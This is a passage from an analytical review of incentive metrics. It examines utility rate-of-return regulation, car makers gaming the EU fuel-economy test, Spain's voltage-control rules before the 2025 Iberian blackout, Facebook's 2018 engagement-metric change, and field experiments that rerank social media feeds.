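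Comparing a utility with itself cannot rule out every other explanation. A regulator who wants new lines, perhaps to create local jobs, may approve a higher return to get them built, so that the investment plan causes the higher return. A regulator may also become friendlier to utilities and approve both higher returns and more projects. A utility can also increase the assets on its books by taking over equipment from a sister company, which adds nothing to the grid.

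Even a purely causal estimate would not show whether the extra capital was excessive. If the return had been too low, raising it would also increase investment, and customers would benefit. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis note that permitting barriers and other obstacles discourage grid investment, so the incentive to overbuild may partly offset an existing shortage. They take no position on how much capital would be best.

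They are more definite about who pays. With the central inputs, the gap costs consumers $6.2 billion a year on the capital that utilities already own. Including the extra capital raises the total to $7.2 billion, with a range of $3.1–10.6 billion. About six-sevenths of the overpayment is therefore a transfer, as in the substation example, and would occur even if no utility had built anything unnecessary. Electricity accounts for more than four-fifths of the total, an amount equal to roughly 3% of investor-owned utilities' revenue from electricity sales in 2019.

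### Why an earlier review found so little

Stephen Law's *Assessing the Averch-Johnson-Wellisz Effect for Regulated Utilities* (2014), a review of the research, found little evidence that the effect was ever important. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis agree that the earlier evidence was weak. Most studies compared different companies at one time, or states with and without regulation. A company that looks overcapitalised in such a comparison may only look that way because its territory is difficult to serve. Many studies also used small samples or data on single power plants. Plant data would also miss extra spending on local wires, where Dunkle Werner and Jarvis found the clearest response.

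The period also matters, because the Averch–Johnson argument predicts excess capital only when the allowed return is above the cost of capital. Bond yields were very high in the early 1980s, and the gap between allowed returns and yields was much smaller than it later became. Calculations using the inputs most favourable to utilities even put allowed returns in the 1980s and 1990s below what shareholders required. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis find that implausible, since utilities kept investing heavily. Still, a narrower gap would have made any effect harder to detect.

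Researchers have also measured different things. Traditionally, they have tested whether a utility uses more capital than it would need to produce its output at the lowest cost, which requires estimating the lowest-cost method. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis measure only how capital changes when the return changes, which is easier to do but provides less evidence about waste.

The two verdicts are closer than they look on how much the investment distortion matters. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis call it "largely second order" for consumers, because the excessive return costs them much more. Their results support the view that utilities respond to the return on capital, but give little support to the popular view that the grid is full of useless equipment.

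### How fuel cards exposed the gaming of car ratings

Burning a litre of a given fuel releases a fixed amount of carbon dioxide, so a car's carbon rating is its fuel rating in different units. European regulators obtained both from a laboratory test called the New European Driving Cycle, in which a professional driver took a car through a set series of speeds on a treadmill. For about a decade the ratings appeared mainly on labels and in advertisements. In 2007 the European Union announced a limit on the average rated emissions of each maker's new cars. It began enforcing the limit in 2012 and tightened it until 2015. A maker that left its range unchanged would have faced an average fine of €1,250 per car. Several governments also began taxing cars by their carbon ratings.

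The testing rules were easy to game. Car makers funded the facilities that ran the tests, and no rule expressly forbade them to submit modified cars. They removed optional equipment to save weight, took off side mirrors, taped over the seams in the bodywork and overinflated the tyres. They could also tune an engine to run efficiently at exactly the speeds in the test. Car makers were largely exploiting loose rules rather than breaking them, unlike in the Volkswagen scandal over local air pollutants.

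Reynaert and Sallee (2019), in *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?*, measured the gap between cars' official and on-road fuel use with data from a Dutch company that supplies fuel cards, mostly to people who drive company cars. At each fill-up, the driver swipes the card and types in the car's mileage. Dividing the litres bought by the distance since the previous fill-up gives the fuel used on the road. The average fill-up was 45 litres after 671 kilometres, or 6.7 litres per 100 kilometres. If the car's official rating were 5.0, the gap would be 34%. A single fill-up can be unreliable because people mistype the mileage or fill only half the tank, but Reynaert and Sallee had 24 million usable transactions from 266,000 drivers between 2004 and 2015.

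The gap between official and on-road fuel consumption was about 12% for the oldest cars in the data and almost 55% for models released in 2014. After adjustment for changes in the mix of cars and in driving conditions, it was 10–15% before the carbon rules and more than 45% in 2014. Official consumption fell from 6.2 litres in 2006 to less than 4 in 2014, while on-road consumption fell only to 5.9. Reynaert and Sallee calculate that about 65% of the apparent improvement since the rules were introduced was false.

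Estimates for the whole European Union are somewhat lower. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, found that the gap rose from 8% in 2001 to 38% in 2014, according to a summary by the Global Fuel Economy Initiative. Part of the ICCT's evidence comes from the same Dutch fuel cards, so the two results are not fully independent. Its other sources include motoring magazines and websites where drivers record their own fuel use. Drivers whose employers pay for their fuel may drive less economically than others, which could make the Dutch gap larger without affecting its growth.

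Some gap between test results and on-road fuel consumption would exist even with honest testing. *Fuel consumption and CO2 emissions from passenger cars in Europe*, a review of the causes, confirms that driving style and traffic matter greatly and adds wind, rain and hills as neglected factors. It estimates that slack in the test procedure contributed 10–20% in 2015, when the total gap was about 40%. If that means percentage points, slack accounts for a quarter to a half of the gap. If it means a share of the gap, slack accounts for only 10–20% of it. But weather and hills cannot explain the gap's rapid growth after 2007 unless they also changed.

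Reynaert and Sallee tested several other explanations for the gap's growth. The gap did not grow faster for diesels, which use about 30% less fuel, as would be expected if falling fuel costs had made drivers more careless. It also widened in litres, so the growth was not merely an effect of dividing by ever smaller official ratings. The gap widened for every car maker they examined, and Renault, Toyota and Ford ended with the largest gaps.

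Because the rules applied to all makers at once and took years to phase in, there was no unaffected group of cars for comparison. Reynaert and Sallee call their evidence of gaming suggestive, though they cannot think of a plausible alternative explanation. They also cite research by Shinsuke Tanaka on Japan, where fuel standards change in steps, which let him compare cars on either side of a step. He also found signs of gaming.

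### Why buyers may have gained

Reynaert and Sallee conclude that car buyers probably gained from the gaming, even if it fooled them completely. This conclusion, which they kept in the published version (2021), depends on what car makers would have done otherwise.

Without a carbon rule, a rating that understates fuel consumption harms buyers and brings them no benefit. The car looks cheaper to run, so the maker can charge more, and some people buy a car they would have rejected had they known its real consumption. Under a strict rule, an honest maker has to change what it sells, either by raising the price of inefficient cars to steer customers toward efficient ones or by fitting fuel-saving technology. Both are costly. Makers that game the rating avoid this cost and pass part of the saving on to buyers through lower prices.

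Deception does less damage in this comparison than one might expect, because a given car burns the same amount of fuel whether or not its label is accurate. A false label harms buyers only if it changes their decision or the price.

To compare the two effects, Reynaert and Sallee estimated what buyers want from car sales in seven European countries before 2008. They then simulated the Dutch market of 2007 under a rule requiring a 5% cut in average rated fuel use. If makers complied honestly by shifting sales towards cars that use less fuel, the median price would rise by €1,860. The table shows how much better or worse off buyers would be, compared with honest compliance, if makers instead gamed the ratings to lower each by 5% and nobody noticed.

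| Required cut | How an honest maker would comply | Buyers' gain from gaming, per household |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | −€24 |
| 3% | Steering sales to efficient models | €16 |
| 5% | Steering sales to efficient models | €215 |
| 10% | Steering sales to efficient models | €615 |
| 5% | Technology that costs as much as buyers will pay for the fuel saving | €73 to €126 |
| 5% | Technology that costs less than that | −€375 |

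In the main 5% case, lower prices are worth €232 to buyers and mistaken choices cost them only €17. In the last row, buyers lose overall because gaming deprives them of technology that would have been worth more than it cost. That row uses the cost estimates from European officials' study of the rule. Many economists consider such engineering estimates too optimistic because they overlook hidden costs. Whether buyers gained therefore depends on the cost of real improvements, which can't be determined from the fuel-card data.

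The euro amounts illustrate the mechanism and are not estimates of what happened in Europe, where the gap grew by at least 30 percentage points, rather than the simulation's 5, and the rule was much stricter. In the simulation, gaming beyond what the rule requires reduces buyers' gains, and buyers start to lose once the gaming exceeds about 9%.

The same simulation shows why honesty would have been hard to sustain. The 5% rule was meant to make car makers compete on efficiency, but it also raised the reward for faking efficiency. A maker that games while the others stay honest raises its profit by an average of 38% under the rule, before the cost of gaming, compared with 20% without the rule. A maker that stays honest while the others game loses 16% under the rule, compared with 10% without it.

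### The cost to the climate

Buyers' gains don't account for harm to the people the carbon rule was meant to protect, many of whom will never own a European car. In the main simulation, gaming leaves average emissions per car 6.3% higher than honest compliance would. This exceeds the 5% cut the rule required, because misled buyers also choose cars that use more fuel. They buy 4.6% more cars too, so total emissions can end up higher than with no rule.

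Reynaert and Sallee value the difference between apparent and actual emission cuts at $1.2 billion a year across Europe from 2010 to 2014, assuming damage of $40 per ton of carbon dioxide. At the $185 per ton that Acemoglu used in his calibration of clean and dirty research, the figure would be about $5.6 billion a year.

*From Laboratory to Road* (Tietge, Díaz and colleagues, 2019) updated the ICCT's estimates of the gap between official and real-world emissions. The Global Fuel Economy Initiative's *New analysis shows real-world fuel economy 'gap' stabilising* reports that official emissions from new cars fell by 30% between 2001 and 2017, but that the growing gap cancelled about two-thirds of the improvement. Real emissions per kilometre therefore fell by roughly a tenth.

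A fuel tax would have been harder to game, since drivers pay it on the fuel they burn. Car makers could still have made their ratings look better to attract customers, but that would not have reduced anyone's tax. Regulators could also have tightened the limit to allow for the gaming, but Reynaert and Sallee point out that the ratings would still mislead buyers and that a tighter limit would encourage more gaming.

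### Consequences for the three claims

Evidence from both industries supports the incentive claim, but the evidence from car makers is stronger. Cars' ratings diverged from their performance on the road soon after the ratings began to determine fines and taxes, and ordinary driving can't explain the size of the gap. Electricity companies responded less, and some of their response could be because regulators wanted more investment.

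The divergence claim holds for the carbon rule if the alternative is the same rule with an accurate test. It is less certain if the alternative is no rule, because some of the improvement in fuel economy was real. For utilities, the data show that customers probably pay too much, which harms them whether or not the equipment is useful. Showing that the grid itself is worse would require estimating what a utility earning a lower return would have built and how many blackouts its customers would have had. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis did not measure reliability.

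Both problems lasted for years. Excess returns have persisted for decades even though regulators had the power to cut them, and the few states with automatic updating rules have done little better. The gap in car ratings had been growing for years and exceeded 30% by the time German newspapers began to report it in 2013. It continued to grow until 2016, shortly before Europe changed the test. Neither study can show whether a better-designed metric would have ended the problem sooner, because in both cases the rules stayed much the same while the damage built up.

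## Two cases in detail: the 2025 Iberian blackout and Facebook's 2018 ranking change

Statistics on many companies can show whether behaviour follows a reward, but not who made which decision or what they knew at the time. Investigators established much of that detail for the blackout that hit Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025, and leaked documents provide it for Facebook's 2018 change to its News Feed. In Spain, power plants earned nothing extra for a service that kept the grid stable. Facebook adopted a new metric meant to serve its users better, then protected it when staff warned that it was doing harm.

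### How a grid controls its voltage

Voltage is the electrical pressure that pushes current along a wire. Spain's largest power lines run at about 400 kilovolts (kV), and power plants disconnect automatically if the voltage rises too far above that. Grid operators control voltage mainly through reactive power, which exists because the grid's current alternates. Coils and capacitors take in energy and return it 100 times a second. This exchange does no useful work on average, but it changes the voltage. Engineers say that coils consume reactive power, which lowers the voltage, and that capacitors produce it, which raises the voltage (Bialek, *The 2025 Iberian Blackout*, 2026).

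A power line consumes reactive power when it carries a lot of power and produces some when it carries little, so voltage tends to rise on lightly used lines. Reactive power is hard to send over long distances, because sending much of it requires an unacceptably large difference in voltage between the two ends. If voltage is too high in the south of Spain, equipment there has to bring it down.

Conventional power plants, such as gas, nuclear and large hydroelectric plants, have spinning generators that can smoothly absorb or produce reactive power as the voltage changes. Solar and wind plants connect to the grid through electronic devices called inverters, which can do the same if their owners set them up for it. Grid operators can also switch on reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power. In Spain, staff switched the reactors on by hand.

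### The sequence on 28 April 2025

ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, convened a panel of 49 experts to investigate the blackout, and the panel published its conclusions in March 2026. ENTSO-E's briefing on the findings, *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), gives the same sequence of events as *Anatomy of a Blackout*, Power Magazine's summary of the 472-page report.

The day was mild and sunny, and solar and wind plants were producing about 70% of Spain's electricity. Red Eléctrica, which operates Spain's transmission grid, had only ten conventional plants available to control voltage. A fire had put one plant out of action, and few of the ten were in the south-west, where most of the solar plants are. The research institute EPRI says the number of large generators online that could control voltage was the lowest in recent years.

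Shortly after noon, power and voltage swung back and forth across the peninsula for about five minutes. Red Eléctrica's *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025) identifies a solar plant in the province of Badajoz as the likely source. At 12:19 a second oscillation began, a well-known kind in which generators in Iberia swing against those in eastern Europe. Operators calmed both by reconnecting spare lines and reducing exports. Those steps left each line carrying less power, which pushed the voltage up. Operators had also switched off some reactors because the voltage had dipped during the oscillations.

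At 12:32 the voltage was still within its limits. Over the next minute, large renewable plants reduced their output by about 500 megawatts (MW), so they absorbed less reactive power. At 12:32:57 a transformer near Granada disconnected. It had been delivering 355 MW to the grid and absorbing 165 megavars of reactive power. The local voltage then rose from below 418 kV to 424 kV. Nineteen seconds later, plants in Badajoz producing 727 MW disconnected, and within about another second a further 928 MW of generation disconnected in five provinces. Each loss reduced the absorption of reactive power and the load on the lines, so the voltage rose further and more plants disconnected.

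As generation fell, automatic defences cut off customers to rebalance supply and demand. Those defences were designed for a shortage of power, and cutting off customers raised the voltage even more. By 12:33:24 the whole peninsula had lost its supply. The blackout affected more than 50 million people and lasted up to 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain.

### What the rules required and what they paid for

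Spain had two sets of rules for voltage control. One, in force since 2000, required conventional plants to adjust their reactive power to the grid voltage and to match the required value at least 75% of the time. The panel found that several large generators missed this standard. The rules set no response time, and plants that fell short faced no economic consequences.

Most renewable plants ran at a fixed power factor, so their reactive power stayed in constant proportion to their electrical output. For example, a solar plant that absorbs 20 megavars while producing 100 MW absorbs only 10 when it cuts production to 50 MW, even if the voltage is already too high. Such a plant complied with the rules while pushing the voltage higher. The same rules covered cogeneration and waste plants. Red Eléctrica calculated that plants under these rules failed to keep even to their power factor in about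 22% of cases.

Neither duty brought in any money. In a note on its reform, the Spanish regulator, the National Markets and Competition Commission (CNMC), describes the old system as one of unpaid obligations (CNMC, 2025). Plants earned most of their income by selling energy, and this sometimes made the voltage less stable. Red Eléctrica points out that solar plants can change their output within seconds when the market price changes. This benefits their owners, but the sudden shift in power flows changes the voltage.

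Network charges gave large consumers the wrong incentive. They penalised consuming too much reactive power but never too little, because they dated from a time when low voltage was the main worry. CNMC's *Resolución de 12 de junio de 2025* (2025), the decision that changed the rules, describes a trial that lifted this penalty and paid volunteers €8 for each megavar-hour they consumed at helpful times. The participants changed their consumption substantially, which supports the incentive claim, although volunteers may be unusually responsive. The trial's standard payment covered only nights, weekends and holidays, so it would not have applied when the blackout happened, around noon on a sunny Monday.

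### Old rules or profit-seeking

The panel found no evidence that power companies decided to neglect an unpaid service in order to make money, although the shortfall among conventional plants is consistent with that explanation. In several cases the generators' settings seemed to be the manufacturer's defaults, which suggests that nobody had given them much thought. Owners of renewable plants did not face the same choice between profit and reliability, because the rules never required them to respond to voltage.

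UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), by a British energy research centre, places more weight on slow governance and weak checks on whether plants did their job. Bialek also thinks the underlying problem was institutional. In his view, Spain concentrated on increasing the share of renewable power and paid less attention to adapting how it ran the grid. If he is right, the government rather than any company was pursuing a narrow target. CNMC's *Informe de recomendaciones y medidas propuestas a raíz del incidente eléctrico* (2026) makes a related point about European market rules, suggesting that integrating markets may have drawn attention away from the physical operation of the grid.

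The companies and industry groups involved disagree about who was to blame, and all of them have a financial or legal interest in the answer. Red Eléctrica says that conventional plants failed to absorb enough reactive power and that other plants disconnected when they should have stayed on. A study commissioned by the power companies' association blames Red Eléctrica for keeping too little voltage control in reserve, according to Strategic Energy's *The blackout could have been prevented* (2025). pv Europe reports that solar industry groups say the law did not allow renewable plants to take part in voltage control.

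The expert panel had less at stake, although its members included staff from Red Eléctrica and CNMC. It named many interacting causes and did not assign liability. Besides the plants' shortfalls, these causes included the manual reactors, the oscillations, and Spain's unusually wide voltage range. Spanish rules let the 400 kV grid reach 435 kV but required some plants to stay connected only up to that same level, which left almost no safety margin. Some plants disconnected before the voltage reached it. The panel could not establish why most of the plants in the last wave disconnected, partly because records were missing.

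The evidence for the divergence claim is stronger than the evidence about motives. The panel's simulations indicate that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the collapse. Portugal required renewable plants above 1 MW to help control voltage, and no Portuguese plant disconnected until the Spanish cascade was well under way. Portugal's grid differs from Spain's in other ways, but its rules show that a better arrangement was feasible.

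### Spain's correction

Red Eléctrica had proposed a new voltage-control procedure in June 2021. CNMC had doubts about the design and ran trials first. In 2023, renewable and conventional plants in Galicia and Andalusia followed voltage instructions in real time, and CNMC concluded that renewable plants could provide the service cheaply. Red Eléctrica submitted a revised proposal in March 2024, and CNMC was still considering it when the blackout happened.

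There were also more immediate warnings. A transcript from the Congreso de los Diputados, Spain's lower house of parliament, records testimony that high voltage had disconnected industrial sites and other installations on 22 April. Some of the same plants disconnected again six days later, in the first seconds of the blackout.

CNMC approved the new procedure on 12 June 2025, 45 days after the blackout. Plants must still provide a basic service and now face penalties if they fail to. Plants of at least 5 MW on the transmission grid can also earn money by following the operator's instructions in real time, and CNMC created a market for extra capacity. By mid-February 2026, 365 installations had applied to join, but only 74 had passed the technical tests. The service began on 17 March, and more than 50 installations were soon delivering it, according to pv magazine. Plants seem to respond to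 payment, but the reform also allowed renewable plants to take part, so the effect of payment cannot be separated from the effect of permission.

The reform is not settled. The power company Naturgy challenged it in court, as CNMC's *Resolución de 15 de octubre de 2025* (2025) records, and CNMC (2026) revised the procedure again in July. The regulator has opened about fifty disciplinary cases against Red Eléctrica and power companies. It suspects some of them of breaking the rules over long periods, but says these breaches would not by themselves explain the blackout, according to apd.cat's *Blackout of 28-A*.

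### Why Facebook changed its feed

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, announced that the News Feed would favour interaction between friends and family. He cited research suggesting that talking with other people was better for users' well-being than passively watching videos. He expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result, but said the change would benefit the business in the long run.

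Documents leaked in 2021 show that the company also made the change because comments, likes and reshares had fallen during 2017, and staff feared that people might eventually stop using Facebook. Metz reported for CNN Business that employees drew up the plan that December after seeing charts of the decline. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a *Wall Street Journal* investigation, gives the most detailed account of the documents. The two motives were compatible. In an internal training video, an employee said that people would probably leave the app if it was bad for them.

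The new metric, "meaningful social interactions" (MSI), gave points to each interaction a post provoked, with multipliers that depended on how closely the people were connected. The feed favoured posts that were predicted to score well. The table applies the 2018 points to two invented posts, without the multipliers.

| Interaction | Points each | Family photo | Political insult |
|---|---|---|---|
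| Like | 1 | 200 | 40 |
| Emoji reaction | 5 | 10 | 40 |
| Reshare without comment | 5 | 0 | 20 |
| Substantial comment | 30 | 5 | 40 |
| **Total points** | | **400** | **1,540** |

The photo gets 215 interactions and the insult only 140, but the insult scores almost four times as much. A long comment was a reasonable sign of a meaningful exchange between friends, but the formula could not distinguish it from a long comment in a quarrel between strangers.

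### The warnings inside Facebook

In autumn 2018 Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that the new ranking rewarded divisive posts. His staff felt pressure to "make bad content or underperform". BuzzFeed had lost 13% of its traffic in the first half of the year, so he had a commercial reason to object. But Facebook's data scientists took up the complaint and warned in a memo of "unhealthy side effects" on political content and news. They found that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts.

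One Polish party's social media team told Facebook's researchers that it estimated the change had shifted its posts from an even balance of positive and negative to 80% negative. Spanish parties told them that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. This is evidence that people outside the company adapted to the metric, although parties may exaggerate how far the algorithm forced them to post negative content.

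However, users found posts from close friends more meaningful and trustworthy than posts from distant acquaintances, as the company had hoped. Time on Facebook fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, while the decline in comments slowed and the number of daily users mostly improved in tests. Yet many users Facebook surveyed in summer 2018 felt their feeds had got worse. On this evidence, the change helped the business more clearly than it helped users.

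Nieman Lab's *One year in, Facebook's big algorithm change* (2019) reports outside data showing that articles on divisive topics gained ground in the year after the change. Those data cannot separate the effect of the ranking from that of a bitter period in politics. Facebook's spokesman, Andy Stone, made a similar objection to the leaked documents, saying that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. Zuckerberg told investors in October 2021 that critics were using the documents selectively to paint a false picture of the company. The documents are not a complete archive, and memos by staff whose job was to find problems will dwell on them, so they are stronger evidence of what the company knew than of how much harm it caused.

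### How far Facebook changed the weights

Facebook's staff proposed several corrections. In April 2019 a data scientist suggested limiting posts once reshares had taken them to people who neither knew nor followed the original author. Others focused on a part of the formula that promoted posts likely to draw comments and shares further down a chain of reshares. When they reduced the effect of that part on posts about health and civic affairs, less false content spread, and Facebook adopted the change in the spring of 2020.

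The team then proposed to extend the change to other subjects. According to a memo by Anna Stepanov, who presented the idea to Zuckerberg, he was open to testing it, but "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." The company had introduced the metric as a means to users' well-being, but now any fix had to avoid materially reducing it. Stepanov's memo is a second-hand account, but it is consistent with Facebook's actions, as the company did not announce until August 2021 that it was expanding tests that put less emphasis on likely comments and shares for political posts.

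Facebook made each emoji reaction worth five likes in 2017, before the MSI change. A staff member warned at the time that this might favour controversial posts, according to The Week's *Facebook reportedly gave the angry emoji 5 times as much weight*. By September 2020 a reaction was worth between zero and two points, according to *How Facebook Fills the Feed*. The company eventually cut the angry reaction's weight to zero, with no effect on engagement, according to *Facebook prioritized 'angry' emoji reaction posts in news feeds*. Facebook had therefore kept a suspect weight for about three years without any apparent commercial need for it.

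### Comparing the two cases

The two failures correspond to different parts of Holmström and Milgrom's model. Spanish plants were paid for selling energy but not for a second task, which regulators barely checked. The remedy was to pay for the second task and penalise plants that failed to do it. Facebook rewarded what it said it wanted, but through a proxy that quarrels could also raise. Its remedy was to weaken the reward by giving comments and reshares less influence where they did the most damage.

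Facebook's case supports the incentive claim more strongly, because publishers and parties described changing what they posted, and the chief executive reportedly made fixes conditional on the metric. The blackout is stronger evidence of divergence, because nobody disputes that losing power for hours is bad, and both Portugal's rules and the simulations suggest a workable alternative. Judging whether Facebook's users would have been better off with another feed requires randomised experiments.

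Both cases are well known because something went wrong, so they cannot show how common such failures are. The Spanish rules had been in force for years without a national blackout, and Facebook made many other changes to its feed that attracted no investigation.

The two cases are more informative about delay. Spain took four years to approve a reform its grid operator had proposed, because regulators had to consult, run trials and fit the new service into European law. Facebook could change a ranking weight without outside permission, but it made its first limited correction about a year and a half after Peretti's complaint. According to Stepanov, Zuckerberg was then unwilling to extend that correction if doing so reduced engagement.

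## Randomised experiments on social media feeds

For years, only the platforms could run experiments that gave similar people different feeds and compared the results. Outsiders can now run them too, by asking volunteers to install a browser extension that rearranges their feeds. They can also use the social network Bluesky, which lets anyone build a feed for other people to use.

### How an engagement ranker works

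Users of Twitter, now called X, write about 400 million posts a day, but each user reads only a few hundred, according to *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good*. Software therefore has to choose which posts each user sees. It removes clearly illegal posts, picks a set of candidates for each user, ranks them and inserts advertisements.

An engagement ranker orders the candidates by predicting what the user would do with each one. Models trained on past behaviour estimate the chance of each action. The ranker multiplies each chance by a weight, adds up the results and sorts the posts by the total:

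score = (weight of a like × chance of a like) + (weight of a reply × chance of a reply) + …

In April 2023, Twitter's ranker predicted ten user actions, including retweeting, replying and lingering on a post for at least two minutes (Milli, Carroll et al., *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, 2025). The company sets the weight of each prediction in a post's score. On X, a predicted reply can count for as much as 27 predicted likes, according to *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh et al., 2026). The table scores two invented posts for the same user, counting only predicted likes and replies.

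| | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score if a reply counts as 27 likes | Score if a reply counts as 5 likes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photo of a kingfisher | 20% | 0.5% | 0.335 | 0.225 |
| Jibe at a rival party's voters | 4% | 2% | 0.580 | 0.140 |

The predictions are the same in both cases, but the higher reply weight puts the jibe first and the lower one puts the photo first. The order switches when a reply counts as much as about 10.7 likes. Whether the company should set the weight above or below that number depends on what it wants the feed to achieve, so better predictions would not settle the choice.

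A company can also include signals other than engagement in the score. Suppose the user has a 1% chance of clicking "show less" on the jibe and a 0.1% chance of clicking it on the photo, and each predicted click counts as minus 50 likes. Even with the higher reply weight, the jibe then scores 0.080 and the photo 0.285. Many platforms already use such clicks, as well as answers to survey questions about individual posts. Milli and colleagues cite a workshop at which experts from seven platforms agreed that using survey answers in ranking can make users more likely to stay. But people answer surveys far less often than they click on posts, so platforms have much less data for predicting the answers, and engagement still dominates ranking.

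### What engagement ranking selects

In February 2023 Milli and colleagues recruited 806 American Twitter users and collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranker would have shown each of them. They also collected the ten tweets a chronological feed would have shown, which were the most recent from the accounts each person followed. Participants answered questions about every tweet, with the two sets mixed together in random order. Because each person judged both sets, differences between people cannot explain the results. The comparison also accounts for people's own decisions to follow angry accounts, although the ranker may have influenced some of those decisions earlier.

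Of the political tweets that the ranker showed, 62% expressed anger and 46% expressed hostility toward the other political side, compared with 52% and 38% in the chronological set. The ranker therefore added to anger that was already common among the accounts people followed. It also showed a larger share of political tweets from the reader's opponents (16%, compared with 11%), so it did not confine people to their own side. However, people felt 0.17 standard deviations worse about their opponents after reading the ranker's tweets.

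Participants also said whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one. They slightly preferred the ranker's choices overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but preferred the chronological set for political tweets, by 0.18 standard deviations. In Twitter's own experiments, people had spent more time on the platform with the ranker than with a chronological feed. So engagement was an adequate proxy for stated preference across the whole feed but a poor one for political tweets.

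Epstein and colleagues looked for a similar mismatch with people's broader values. In autumn 2024 they asked 715 American X users about 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition and achievement, and used a language model to label the values expressed in posts. They then compared each person's ranking of the values with a ranking by how often the values appeared in posts from accounts the person followed, and with another by how strongly X's ranker promoted posts expressing them. A correlation of 1 would mean two rankings matched exactly, and −1 that one was the reverse of the other.

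The average correlation was 0.30 for the accounts people followed but −0.15 for what the ranker promoted. The negative correlation was much stronger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04). When the researchers repeated the study, the correlation for Republicans was slightly positive.

Epstein and colleagues suspect the weight on replies is partly to blame. People mostly liked and reposted content that fitted their values, but Democrats' replies leaned slightly the other way, perhaps because they were arguing. If a ranker counts arguments as a sign of interest, it will show people more posts to argue with. The evidence for this explanation is thin. The researchers recorded 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people, and replies made up only 6.8% of engagement, or about 65 replies if that share applies to the same data. They did not change anyone's feed, and they say the explanation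 still needs to be tested in an experiment.

### Ranking by what people say they want

Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed based on stated preferences. They scored roughly 20 tweets for each person, giving a tweet 1 if the person wanted more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they did not, and kept the ten highest-scoring tweets. This feed contained less anger and sadness and more happiness than Twitter's.

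It also showed fewer partisan tweets, almost entirely because it dropped tweets from the reader's political opponents. Attacks on the reader's own side became less common, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common as before. A company that gave people what they asked for might therefore make them less angry but give them a more one-sided view of politics.

A small adjustment avoided much of this problem. Because there were only three possible answers, many tweets had the same score, and the researchers had broken ties at random. When they broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility, the feed became much less hostile without showing people more tweets from their own side. They had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, half of which Twitter had selected for engagement. A platform could search a much larger pool for civil posts by political opponents.

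People can also choose the values in their feed directly. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026) reranked people's X feeds by the values they considered important, in experiments with 141 and 250 participants. Participants could tell the new feed from X's usual one, but this became harder when they adjusted several values at once.

Across 188 of these feeds, the new order of the same posts was almost unrelated to X's, with an average correlation of 0.06. Ziv Epstein, who worked on both studies, warned in Stanford University's *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage* that feeds based on stated values could do little more than echo personal tastes. Nobody in these studies had a new feed for weeks, so the studies cannot show whether people would have used it less.

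### What redesigned feeds cost

In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (2022), George Beknazar-Yuzbashev and co-authors measured what a platform loses by removing toxic content. For six weeks, a browser extension hid toxic posts and comments from a random subset of 742 Facebook, Twitter and YouTube users. Users in that subset spent less time on the platforms and saw fewer advertisements than the others, and what they wrote became less toxic. This is direct evidence that a platform funded by advertising can lose money by removing toxic content, which gives it an incentive to leave that content up.

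In another six-week experiment, which ran in two waves, one of them during the 2024 US election campaign, a filter removed toxic posts from some users' feeds. Those users' symptoms of anxiety and depression rose by 0.15 standard deviations, and the share with at least moderate symptoms rose by about 12 percentage points. Users may have felt lonelier, and they may have judged their own conduct more harshly because they saw less bad behaviour by others. If the result holds up, removing toxic posts serves one wider value, civility, but harms another, users' wellbeing.

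Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, changed users' exposure to a narrower category of posts. They recruited 1,256 X users for a ten-day experiment in the summer of 2024. A language model flagged political posts that expressed at least four of eight attitudes, such as hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between parties. After three days with no change, the extension pushed flagged posts far down the feed for some participants and added more of them for others. Comparison groups kept their ordinary feeds.

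Piccardi and colleagues measured affective polarisation, or dislike of people who support the other party, by asking participants to rate their feelings toward the other side from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer flagged posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer than their comparison group, and those who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees colder. The researchers equate each shift with at least three years of change in American society. The estimates are imprecise, and the warming could plausibly be anywhere from 0.15 to 4.1 degrees. Participants who saw fewer flagged posts also reported less anger and sadness while scrolling, but this effect had disappeared by the final survey.

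The effect on X's engagement is less clear. In the 2024 version, Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in time spent, likes or reposts, and Milli and colleagues cited that result as a reason for optimism. The final version, *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, appeared in *Science* in November 2025. It found that people shown fewer hostile posts spent less time on X and gave fewer likes, according to The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*. The earlier estimates also suggested declines but were too uncertain to establish them.

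*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) was a larger experiment that tested whether other designs could avoid that drawback. It assigned 9,386 desktop users of Facebook, Reddit and X to their ordinary feeds or to one of five alternatives for up to six months around the 2024 election. Two of the alternatives promoted posts with qualities such as compassion and reasoning, and one of these also demoted insults and outrage. A third added news from reliable and politically varied sources. The last two replaced some political posts, one with posts that both Democrats and Republicans should find valuable and the other with posts that challenged stereotypes of the parties.

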